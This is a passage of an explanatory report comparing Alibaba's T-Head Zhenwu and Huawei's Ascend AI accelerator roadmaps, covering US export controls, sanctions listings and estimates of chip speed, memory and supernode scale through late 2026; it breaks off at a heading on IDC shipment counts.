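# Alibaba's T-Head and Huawei's Ascend in China's AI chip race

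## Alibaba, Huawei and the reports of May 2026

Alibaba and Huawei, two of China's largest technology companies, both design AI accelerators, also called AI chips, which train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, leads the world in these chips. Since 2022 the United States has limited what Nvidia may sell to China, and Chinese designers have competed for the customers it cannot fully serve. Huawei, known abroad mainly for telephone networks and smartphones, has led the Chinese designers with its Ascend line. Alibaba, an online retailer that also runs a large cloud computing business, came later with its Zhenwu line.

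Alibaba founded its chip design unit, T-Head, in 2018. Its early products included the Hanguang 800, a chip for running finished AI models, and the Yitian 710, a general-purpose server processor. For years its main customer was Alibaba's own cloud. Zhenwu chips are still used largely through that cloud, so outside firms can depend on them without owning them. Chan (2026) reported in *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* that the chips sit in Alibaba's data centres and provide computing to the company and its cloud clients.

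Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in the same year, 2018, and sells them in complete systems that include networking and software. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and in 2020 it barred foreign factories that use American technology from making Huawei's chips. Huawei has therefore developed Ascend almost entirely under sanctions, whereas T-Head spent its first years under rules that applied to China in general and did not name Alibaba.

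On 20 May 2026 Alibaba launched an AI accelerator, the Zhenwu M890. According to Reuters' *Alibaba unveils new AI chip in push for domestic alternatives* (2026), the company claimed three times the performance of the previous model, the 810E, and aimed the chip at AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Alibaba also named two successors, the V900 for 2027 and the J900 for 2028, a plan that Business Standard (2026) compared to one Huawei had announced the year before. Also in May, Huawei described a way of designing chips that shortens the time signals take to travel, instead of shrinking the transistors further. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Huawei hopes to bring the design to its Ascend processors by 2030.

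In late May Reuters published a broader report on Alibaba's ambitions, saying the company wanted to catch up with Huawei in chips and DeepSeek in AI models. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose freely downloadable models compete with Alibaba's Qwen family. Reuters judged that Huawei's dominance was not secure, and noted that T-Head's roadmap resembled the one Huawei had published less than a year earlier. It also said that Alibaba, unlike Huawei, was not a target of US sanctions, though that claim has since become harder to maintain.

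### What an AI accelerator does

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. Running the model means multiplying these parameters by numbers that represent the user's text and adding up the results, billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at once, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel.

Designers quote the speed of an accelerator in PFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of arithmetic operations per second. The figure means little without the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Fewer bits mean less precision, but the numbers take up less memory and the chip can usually process more of them per second. The same chip might reach one PFLOPS at FP16 and four at FP4, if its circuits support the smaller format.

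Training and inference place different demands on this hardware. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) on thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging their corrections. Inference means using the finished model, with its parameters fixed. The model first processes the user's prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and keep its arithmetic units busy. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each new token.

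That second stage explains why a fast chip can be slow in practice. A model with 100 billion parameters in FP8 fills 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, the accelerator now at the center of the trade dispute, reads about 4.8 terabytes per second from its memory, so it can go through the whole model 48 times a second and generate at most 48 tokens per second for a single user. Each token needs about 200 billion operations (a multiplication and an addition per parameter), so at roughly 2 PFLOPS the H200 could in principle do 10,000 tokens a second. With one user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity would sit idle. Operators can use much of this capacity by serving many users together, since one pass through the parameters then yields a token for each of them. But every conversation also takes up memory, and an agent's conversations are long. Alibaba accordingly stressed memory and communication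 as well as speed in its launch claims for the M890.

Huawei has responded to the same problem by splitting its Ascend 950 generation into two variants, the 950PR and the 950DT. The 950PR is for reading prompts and running recommendation systems, such as those that pick products or videos. The 950DT is for generating output and training, which need faster memory.

This fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits in stacks beside the processor in the same package. It is hard to make, and in 2024 SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produced practically all of it, so a Chinese designer with a good processor could still lack the memory to go with it.

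Large models also do not fit on one accelerator. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, by Chan's account. In FP8 they would fill 2.4 terabytes, so the parameters alone would need 18 H200s, which hold 141 gigabytes each. The accelerators then have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly. Interconnect bandwidth measures how much data each can exchange with the others per second, and when it is low, the processors sit idle waiting for data. A supernode is a group of accelerators with links fast enough for the whole group to work as one machine. Huawei calls its supernodes SuperPoDs. They combine thousands of chips, and the company announced new ones for late 2026 and late 2027, according to Value the Markets' *How Huawei plans to outperform global tech leaders with less powerful chips*. Huawei aims to compensate for less powerful chips by using more of them and connecting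 them with fast links, which takes more electricity and equipment.

Software is one reason buyers may prefer an older Nvidia chip to a newer Chinese one. Programmers usually rely on a layer of libraries to translate their programs for an accelerator instead of writing its instructions directly. Nvidia's layer is CUDA, which AI developers have used for well over a decade, and Huawei's is CANN. A program tuned for one may run slowly or not at all on the other until someone rewrites parts of it.

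People also count chips in different units. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, then cuts the disc into pieces called dies. A chip is a package of one or more dies, and Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two. A card is a chip mounted with its memory and connectors, ready to go into a server. Most shipment counts are of cards. A million 910C dies therefore make at most half a million cards, and fewer if some fail. Yield is the share of chips that work to specification.

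Companies such as T-Head design chips and leave the manufacturing to a foundry. TSMC in Taiwan is the most advanced foundry, and SMIC is the largest in China. Because US rules bar Huawei from using TSMC, it relies on SMIC, which prints circuits with an older generation of machines, as *Huawei's 'Chip Queen' Throws Down the Gauntlet* explains. Since 2019, China has been unable to import the most advanced circuit-printing machines, the extreme ultraviolet type made by the Dutch company ASML, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Huawei Bets on Speed Over Shrinking Transistors to Sidestep US Chip Sanctions*.

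### American and Chinese rules

US rules cover finished chips, the means to make them and, since November 2026, renting chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

On 2 December 2024, BIS sharply tightened controls on chipmaking. A new rule added HBM and more chipmaking equipment to the goods that need an export licence, and extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made products (Covington, 2024). The extension matters because most HBM comes from South Korea. BIS also moved to refuse nearly all licences for supplies to SMIC, with a softer policy for production on older 200-millimetre wafers (Holland & Knight, 2024).

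In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that it presented as a way to help foundries check their customers (BIS, 2025). A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless someone can show otherwise. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to do that. A designer whom BIS has approved or authorised can attest that the chip falls below the performance limit. The foundry can also package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and verify its transistor count, or an approved packaging company can verify the count. The rule affects T-Head more than Huawei, which had already lost access to TSMC. A Chinese designer that is not blacklisted can still approach a foreign foundry, but it has difficulty getting a powerful accelerator made. In November 2026 BIS further narrowed the options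 for chips from designers without approval (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Washington has loosened its controls on finished chips, then partly tightened them again. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began judging applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to US customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips that entered the country on their way to China incurred a 25% tariff.

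Licensing data that a US House of Representatives committee released in November 2026 indicate how many US accelerators Alibaba wanted. By May, Commerce had cleared 272,000 for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Alibaba had applied for about 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The other three companies received permission for everything they requested. An application does not commit a company to buy, and a company that expects cuts may well ask for more than it needs. Still, the gap of some 875,000 chips suggests that Alibaba has a use for very many T-Head accelerators, whether or not they are as good as Nvidia's.

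A buyer needed Beijing's approval as well as a US licence. Beijing wants Chinese firms to use Chinese processors and decides which Nvidia chips may enter the country. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Analysts consulted for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the purchases as a temporary remedy for a shortage of training capacity and saw no change in the aim of self-sufficiency. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the H200s that each company had a US licence to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James,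 2026).

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing's Import Curbs*, which cites Reuters for these figures, adds that Beijing wanted companies to turn first to domestic processors for inference. That policy is sensible, since inference depends less on networking and software than training does. It also gives T-Head and Huawei a protected market in inference, while training remains the work for which Chinese firms most want Nvidia's chips. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China altogether, and gave no reason.

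Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been able to rent them lawfully over the internet, from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips that go to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so quoting a chip's speed in a smaller number format does not by itself raise its score. An H200 scores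 a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit, which is very few for a company that trains large models.

CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reported that Alibaba had warned the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. The rule leaves Alibaba more dependent on T-Head than it was in May.

### Whether Alibaba is a target of US sanctions

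Reuters' statement in May that Alibaba was not a target needs two corrections by December.

The Pentagon acted first, publishing a new version of its list of "Chinese military companies" on 8 June 2026. The list is known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. The new version added 65 entities by WilmerHale's count (*Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026), including Alibaba. Alibaba had already appeared in a version that the Pentagon posted in February and withdrew within minutes (Fortune, 2026). The June list also restored two Chinese memory manufacturers, one of them ChangXin Memory Technologies.

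The Pentagon justifies the classification by saying that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with the state body that supervises government-owned companies, and that it contributes to China's defence industry through its ties to the industry ministry. Alibaba denies any military affiliation and sued in June. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) found that the public evidence in the case consists mostly of news reports, many of them about Alibaba's role in censorship. On censorship, Alibaba responds that every company in China, including American ones, has to obey Chinese law.

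The listing has fairly little practical effect on a chip designer. It imposes no formal sanctions, but it restricts Pentagon contracts with Alibaba and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of Alibaba's products through third parties, as Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* explains. The 26 October injunction is narrow, letting Alibaba keep lobbyists who also work for Pentagon contractors. Alibaba stays on the list while the case continues.

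The second correction is more serious, though it concerns a small part of the group. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* described this as possibly the first such action against any Alibaba unit. The department saw a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling chips. Apex had financed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia hardware and that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. The department also listed six companies in the Megaspeed group that day. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. American suppliers now need a licence to deal with Apex, and BIS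 will probably refuse it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

None of this applies directly to T-Head. An Entity List entry has normally covered only the company it names. A BIS rule would extend each entry to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. Even then, the rule would extend listings only from owners to the companies they own, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Apex sits below Alibaba's cloud holding company, so its listing would not extend to the parent or to T-Head. If Alibaba Group itself were listed, the rule could extend that listing to T-Head.

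T-Head still faces fewer US legal restrictions than Huawei, but its parent is now on one US list and a sister company is on another. The Commerce Department could end T-Head's advantage with a single notice.

### What catching up would mean

Alibaba could match Huawei's published specifications and still ship far fewer cards. It could have orders for more cards than its foundry and memory suppliers can support. Its chips could match Ascend's quoted speed but run real models more slowly, or run them well but find few users outside Alibaba. It could also win those users by selling at a loss. Roadmaps, shipment counts, production estimates, technical tests, deployment records and company accounts each help assess a different possibility, and the people who produce them have different reasons to overstate. The contest with DeepSeek needs separate evidence, because a company can train an excellent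 model on Nvidia's chips without showing how good its own chips are.

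## What the companies' roadmaps promise

A chip roadmap is a company's public list of the processors it plans to sell, with dates and some specifications. Customers use it to plan data centres, and investors and officials read it too, so the company has good reason to make it look impressive. It is the best public evidence of what the engineers are aiming for, but it omits quantities, prices and yields. Its speeds are theoretical maximums, which designers can calculate before a working chip exists.

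### T-Head's roadmap

T-Head published its roadmap at Alibaba's cloud summit on 20 May 2026, the day it launched the M890. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* (2026) lists the chip's main specifications, including 144 GB of HBM and a connection to other chips of up to 800 GB/s. Its predecessor, the 810E, which T-Head had officially presented only in January, has 96 GB of an older type of HBM and a 700 GB/s connection. T-Head put the M890's overall performance at three times that of the 810E, which was reportedly about as good as the H20, a slowed-down accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US limits. According to Alibaba's announcement, the M890 also handles number formats from 32 bits down to FP4.

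The V900 was to follow in the third quarter of 2027, with 216 GB of memory, a 1,200 GB/s interconnect and three times the performance of the M890. T-Head promised a major advance in architecture for the J900, due in the third quarter of 2028, but gave no numbers.

At its annual Apsara conference in Hangzhou on 22 September, Alibaba moved the V900's mass production and commercial release to the first quarter of 2027, two quarters earlier than it had planned in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026). Chief executive Eddie Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. The memory, the interconnect and the threefold gain had all been in the May roadmap, though much of the coverage treated them as news. The new elements were the earlier date, Wu's claim and a much larger supernode.

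理財周刊's (Taiwan's Money Weekly) *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026) attributed the earlier date to Alibaba's anxiety about China's shortage of computing power. Rivalry is another possible reason, because Huawei had moved its own next chip to the same quarter five days before the Apsara conference. T-Head could not have brought its chip forward by half a year in five days, so it must already have been working to the faster schedule, but Huawei's move may have influenced how prominently Alibaba announced it. Alibaba has kept to the new date since. On 19 November, when Alibaba published its quarterly results, its cloud unit repeated both the first-quarter date and the claim that the chip is China's most powerful, as 凤凰网's *阿里云真武V900芯片明年一季度量产，AI超节点集群可扩至50万卡* (2026) reported.

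### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei had published its plans eight months before T-Head. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced four chips in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, his keynote at the 2025 Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai (Xu, 2025). The 950PR would come in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028. Xu said Huawei would generally release one generation a year, each with double the computing power of the last. He admitted that Huawei was still working out some of the 970's specifications.

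The 950PR and 950DT use the same die but different memory, and Huawei designed both kinds itself. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) lists 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s for the 950PR and 144 GB at 4 TB/s for the 950DT. Xu presented the 950PR's slower memory as a way for buyers to save money, since reading prompts does not need the fast type.

In slides dated 22 April, Huawei (2026) still scheduled the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. It revised the plan at the next Huawei Connect, on 17 September 2026, where David Wang, another of the rotating chairmen, gave the keynote. Huawei now divided the 960 into two variants, as it had the 950. *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (Huawei, 2026), the company's summary of the speech, schedules the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR for the third quarter, one quarter earlier.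 The 970 would follow in 2028 and a new chip, the 980, in 2029. Wang named no quarter for either, and credited the expected gains to what Huawei calls tau scaling, the method of shortening signal times that it had described in May.

The two companies' first-quarter dates may not refer to the same event. Alibaba's announcement says the V900 will be in mass production and on sale. The Chinese version of Huawei's summary, reproduced in e-works' *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*, says only that the 960DT will be "ready" (就绪) by then, while AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported a "launch". A chip can be ready months before customers receive it in quantity.

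Huawei changed specifications as well as dates. In 2025 Xu had announced a single 960 with 4 PFLOPS at FP4, and Forrester listed it with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s. The 960DT keeps those figures, while the 960PR reaches 8 PFLOPS at FP4 but has only 192 GB of memory at 2.4 TB/s. The 970's planned speed fell from 4 PFLOPS to 3.6 at FP8 and rose from 8 to 14 at FP4. Developers use FP4 mostly for inference and FP8 for training as well, so the revision made Huawei's plans considerably more ambitious for running models and slightly less so for training them. The 970 also falls short of the rule of doubling at FP8, where it will be 1.8 times as fast as the 960DT, and it will have the same amount of memory.

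### The two roadmaps side by side

The table takes T-Head's figures from TrendForce and Tom's Hardware, and Huawei's from the fullest list of them, in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). "Unpublished" means the company gave no figure when it announced the chip. An asterisk marks figures that Huawei calls preliminary.

| Chip | Date first promised | Revised date | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
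|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu M890 | Launched May 2026 | None | Unpublished | Unpublished | 144 GB | Unpublished | 0.8 TB/s |
| Zhenwu V900 | Q3 2027 | Q1 2027 | Unpublished | Unpublished | 216 GB | Unpublished | 1.2 TB/s |
| Zhenwu J900 | Q3 2028 | None | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | None | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
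| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | None | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | None | 7.2* | 28* | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s* | 8.0 TB/s* |

All the gaps are in T-Head's rows. Tom's Hardware notes that Alibaba also left out the V900's manufacturing process, foundry and power consumption. Huawei was more open about performance, but Clubic's *Huawei dévoile ses nouvelles puces IA et accélère son offensive contre NVIDIA* points out that it didn't name the process or foundry for the 960 series either. Both companies may have political reasons for this, since a foundry that makes advanced chips for either of them risks attention from Washington. Memory bandwidth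 could be similarly sensitive, because it would indicate which generation of HBM T-Head has obtained under US export controls. T-Head's reason for withholding the speed is less clear.

Two trade press articles, Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA's Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* and Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* (2026), give the M890's speed as 0.6 PFLOPS at FP16. This can be roughly compared with the speed of the Ascend 910C, which Huawei has sold since early 2025. Xu said that a system with 384 of these chips delivers up to 300 PFLOPS, which works out to about 0.78 per chip. That figure is presumably for FP16, since the 910C does not support FP8. The 910C has 128 GB of memory and a 784 GB/s interconnect, compared with 144 GB and 800 GB/s for the M890.

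On paper, T-Head was more than a year behind Huawei in May 2026. Its best chip resembled Huawei's best chip of early 2025, with the useful addition of FP8 and FP4. T-Head's roadmap has it matching or passing Huawei by the end of March 2027, and all of that progress would have to come from the V900.

### Whether the V900 is China's most powerful AI chip

Wu's claim is narrower in Chinese than in most English reports. The November announcement describes the V900 as having the greatest computing performance of any AI chip developed in China, which excludes Nvidia's chips and doesn't cover memory. *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, more cautiously describes the chip as "leading" (领先). Alibaba hasn't published the V900's speed to support either description, but one can estimate it from the M890.

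If the M890 does 0.6 PFLOPS at FP16 and the threefold gain applies at the same format, the V900 would do 1.8. Halving the bits usually lets a chip do twice as many operations, so the V900 would reach 3.6 PFLOPS at FP8, against 2 for the 960DT, and 7.2 at FP4, against 4. Alibaba would be right by a wide margin, at least until the 960PR arrived in the third quarter with its 8 PFLOPS at FP4.

The estimate depends on which number formats Alibaba compared. Chipmakers sometimes compare a new chip at a smaller number format with an old chip at a larger one, as Nvidia did when it compared its Blackwell chips at FP4 with their predecessors at FP8. If Alibaba compared the V900 at FP8 with the M890 at FP16, the V900 reaches only 1.8 PFLOPS at FP8, slightly less than the 960DT. Alibaba could have compared both chips at FP8, since the M890 already supports it, but it has not said that it did.

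Sparsity could also halve the estimate. Some accelerators can skip multiplications by zero, which can double their speed on models arranged so that two of every four parameters are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed, but most models are not arranged this way, so the ordinary speed, called dense, is the one that matters to most customers. If the M890's 0.6 PFLOPS assumes sparsity, its dense speed is 0.3 PFLOPS, and the estimate for the V900 is again 1.8 PFLOPS at FP8.

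There is some reason to suspect that the M890's 0.6 PFLOPS includes the speedup from sparsity. Mujtaba compares the figure to Nvidia's A100, which does 0.31 PFLOPS dense and 0.62 with sparsity. But the same article says the M890 is three times as fast as the H20, which does about 0.15 PFLOPS dense. That would put the M890 at about 0.44 dense, between the 0.3 expected if its 0.6 figure includes sparsity and the 0.6 expected if it doesn't.

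| Assumption | V900 at FP8, PFLOPS | Compared with the 960DT's 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The M890 does 0.6 dense at FP16, and the gain applies at the same format | 3.6 | 1.8 times as fast |
| The M890 is three times as fast as an H20, and the gain applies at the same format | 2.7 | 1.3 times as fast |
| The M890 does 0.6 dense, and Alibaba compared the V900 at FP8 with the M890 at FP16 | 1.8 | 10% slower |
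| The 0.6 assumes sparsity, and the gain applies at the same format | 1.8 | 10% slower |
| The 0.6 assumes sparsity, and Alibaba also compared FP8 with FP16 | 0.9 | Less than half as fast |

Under the most generous assumption, the M890 does 0.6 PFLOPS dense at FP16 and should do about 1.2 at FP8, more than the 1 PFLOPS of Huawei's 950DT. That would have made it the fastest Chinese chip on paper in May, but in its announcement that month Alibaba called it only T-Head's own most powerful processor. This is weak evidence against the 3.6 figure, since companies may not advertise every advantage.

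Whether the claim holds also depends on which Huawei chip the V900 is compared with. When Wu made the claim, the 950 series was on sale, but the V900 and the 960DT were not. The V900 beats the 950 series under every assumption except the last. The claim is most doubtful for the period when customers will be able to buy the V900, because Huawei plans to have the 960DT ready in the same quarter.

The same confusion about sparsity affects comparisons with Nvidia. The H200 of 2023 reaches 4 PFLOPS at FP8 with sparsity, but its dense speed is about 2. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* compares the higher figure with the 960DT's 2 PFLOPS and concludes that Huawei's 2027 chip will be half as fast. If Huawei's figure is also dense, the 960DT matches the H200 in arithmetic speed and has twice the memory bandwidth. Clubic lists Nvidia's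 newer Rubin chip at 17.5 PFLOPS dense at FP8, nearly nine times the 960DT's speed and almost five times the V900's on the most generous assumption.

#### Memory may matter more than speed

Even a V900 with 3.6 PFLOPS might run many models more slowly than a 960DT, because memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip generates text. With a model of 100 billion parameters in FP8 and a single user, the 960DT's 9.6 TB/s allows at most 96 tokens a second. If the V900's memory were only as fast as the 950DT's, at 4 TB/s, the limit would be 40. Serving many users at once would narrow the gap, but less for AI agents with very long histories.

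Reading the prompt depends mainly on computing speed. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about two thousand trillion operations on this model, which the 960DT would complete in one second and a chip with 3.6 PFLOPS in a little over half a second. The V900 could therefore be the best Chinese chip for reading long documents but a mediocre one for writing answers. Huawei accepts the same compromise in the 960PR. It has the highest FP4 speed of any chip due in 2027 on either roadmap, but its 2.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth limits it to 24 tokens a second in the example above.

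The 960DT is ahead of the V900 on the specifications that both companies have published. It has 288 GB of memory against 216 GB, so nine 960DTs or twelve V900s could hold the 2.4 terabytes of Qwen3.8-Max's parameters in FP8. Its interconnect is almost twice as fast, at 2.2 TB/s against 1.2 TB/s, unless the companies measure speed differently, for example if only one counts traffic in both directions. Money Weekly, which made the same comparison in September, remarked that the company that had disclosed the least was making the loudest claims. It suggested judging the V900 by its performance per watt and per dollar instead, but Alibaba has not released the power consumption needed to calculate performance per watt.

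The claim may be true of arithmetic, but the public figures aren't enough to tell. It will probably be false of the chip as a whole from the day the 960DT goes on sale.

### Supernodes on the roadmaps

The biggest change in T-Head's plans may be the number of chips it can link. The company sells the M890 in a 128-chip server, but its switch connects only 64 of them at full bandwidth, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. T-Head says that more than 1,000 V900s will work as one machine, all at full bandwidth and each able to address the others' memory directly. This could help more than a faster processor would when a model is too large for any single chip.

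In 2025 Huawei's Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. He compared it with a 144-processor system that Nvidia planned for 2026, saying Huawei's would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor would have more than eight times the computing power of a Huawei chip.

In September 2026 Wang presented another SuperPoD, the Atlas 960E, which links up to 4,096 Ascend 960s and delivers about 8,000 PFLOPS at FP8, the same as the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips. A thousand V900s would deliver between 1,800 and 3,600 PFLOPS on most of the assumptions above, so Huawei's planned machine would be more than twice as powerful even if T-Head had the faster chip. Huawei connects the 960E with optical parts beside the processors, and says that 5,500 of them replace 48,000 conventional optical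 modules and save over 550 kilowatts. Clubic notes that Huawei did not give the system's total power consumption.

Both companies also advertised clusters, of up to 500,000 cards for Alibaba and up to a million for Huawei. A cluster consists of many supernodes that exchange data over a slower data centre network, and the number of cards is a poor measure of how much useful work they do together. Money Weekly gives the example of a 500,000-card cluster at 30% utilisation, which does less work than a 300,000-card cluster at 60%. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training job achieves.

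Huawei argues that large SuperPoDs raise this share. According to its summary of the keynote, communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of traditional servers, and a simulation in Huawei's own laboratory found that SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips increased utilisation 2.75 times over eight-chip servers. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If communication takes 40% of the time, eliminating it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. A gain of 2.75 times would require communication to take at least 64% of the time, or savings of some other kind. SuperPoDs plausibly improve utilisation, but buyers should treat the size of the gain as a marketing claim until someone measures it on a real cluster.

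### Promises and deliveries so far

Huawei's 950PR, due by the end of March 2026, is the only chip on either roadmap whose promised quarter has passed. The slides of late April still listed it for the first quarter, and by September Huawei was describing supernodes of the 950 generation as in large-scale commercial use. Huawei therefore delivered the chip at most a few months late. It is unclear whether the first customers received it by the end of March, because Huawei's public statements give a target quarter but no delivery date.

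The 950DT is due by the end of December, so it is not late yet. In September Huawei said that tests of the chip had produced good results and that it expected many Chinese developers to start training models on it in 2027. That is compatible with a fourth-quarter release, but it suggests that few customers will do much training on the chip before 2027.

Xu had said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would use the 950DT and become available in the fourth quarter of 2026, so it is unclear how it could be in large-scale commercial use in September, when Huawei was still reporting on tests of the chip. The most likely explanation is that the machines in use contain the 950PR, which Xu had said would also come in SuperPoD servers. They may also be much smaller than the one in the keynote. Tom's Hardware reports that the Atlas 950 Huawei showed publicly in July had 1,024 accelerator cards, an eighth of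 the advertised maximum, and suspects that limited supply or the effort of rewriting software has slowed adoption. Huawei seems to have roughly kept to its dates but delivered less than the full specification.

T-Head has no comparable record. It presented both the 810E and the M890 as finished products, so the V900 is the first Zhenwu chip with a date that outsiders can check. T-Head has also not said when the M890 entered volume production. Alibaba offered the 128-chip server through its cloud from the day of the launch, so at least some chips existed in May. Peddie writes that 560,000 units were already "out the door" by then, but TrendForce makes clear that this number covers the whole Zhenwu series. According to 赵, M890 supernodes were in large-scale use by 22 September and had run models with more than two trillion parameters. Volume production must therefore have begun by the summer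 of 2026, and quite possibly before the launch.

Launching the 960DT earlier also does not mean Huawei will make more chips overall. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* took the new schedule as a sign of growing confidence, which seems right for the chip's design. But Xu said in the same week that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand in China alone. If the 960DT has to share production lines with the 950s, launching it earlier may mean making fewer 950s.

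The V900's date looks harder to meet given what Wu said in August 2026, a month before the Apsara conference. He said a "second-generation" T-Head chip would tape out later that year, meaning that its finished design would go to the foundry. Wu cannot have meant the M890, which customers were already using, and the J900 is not due until 2028. The V900 fits best because it is the next Zhenwu chip and T-Head's roadmap gives it a significantly upgraded version of the company's architecture, which would explain "second-generation". The main alternative is a server processor, since T-Head also plans two new Yitian models for 2027.

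If Wu did mean the V900, the schedule is very tight. An advanced chip typically spends three months or more in the foundry before packaging and testing, and getting from tape-out to volume production often takes most of a year. A V900 that taped out at the start of September would have seven months until the end of March, and one that taped out in December would have less than four. T-Head would also have had no working V900s to measure when Wu repeated the threefold gain at the Apsara conference, so the number would have come from simulation. But Alibaba announced a server containing the V900 there, so samples may have existed and Wu may have had another chip in mind in August. If the V900 was the chip, a serious flaw in its first design would make it miss the first quarter, because T-Head would have to change the circuit and send it through the foundry again.

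## How many chips each company has shipped

No customer has a V900 or a 960DT yet, so shipments of older accelerators show the current gap between Alibaba and Huawei better than the companies' plans for 2027 do. The most widely quoted counts come from IDC, an American market research firm that estimates how many accelerator cards each supplier ships in China. IDC sells its detailed reports to clients, but Reuters saw two of them in 2026 and published the main figures.

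### IDC's count

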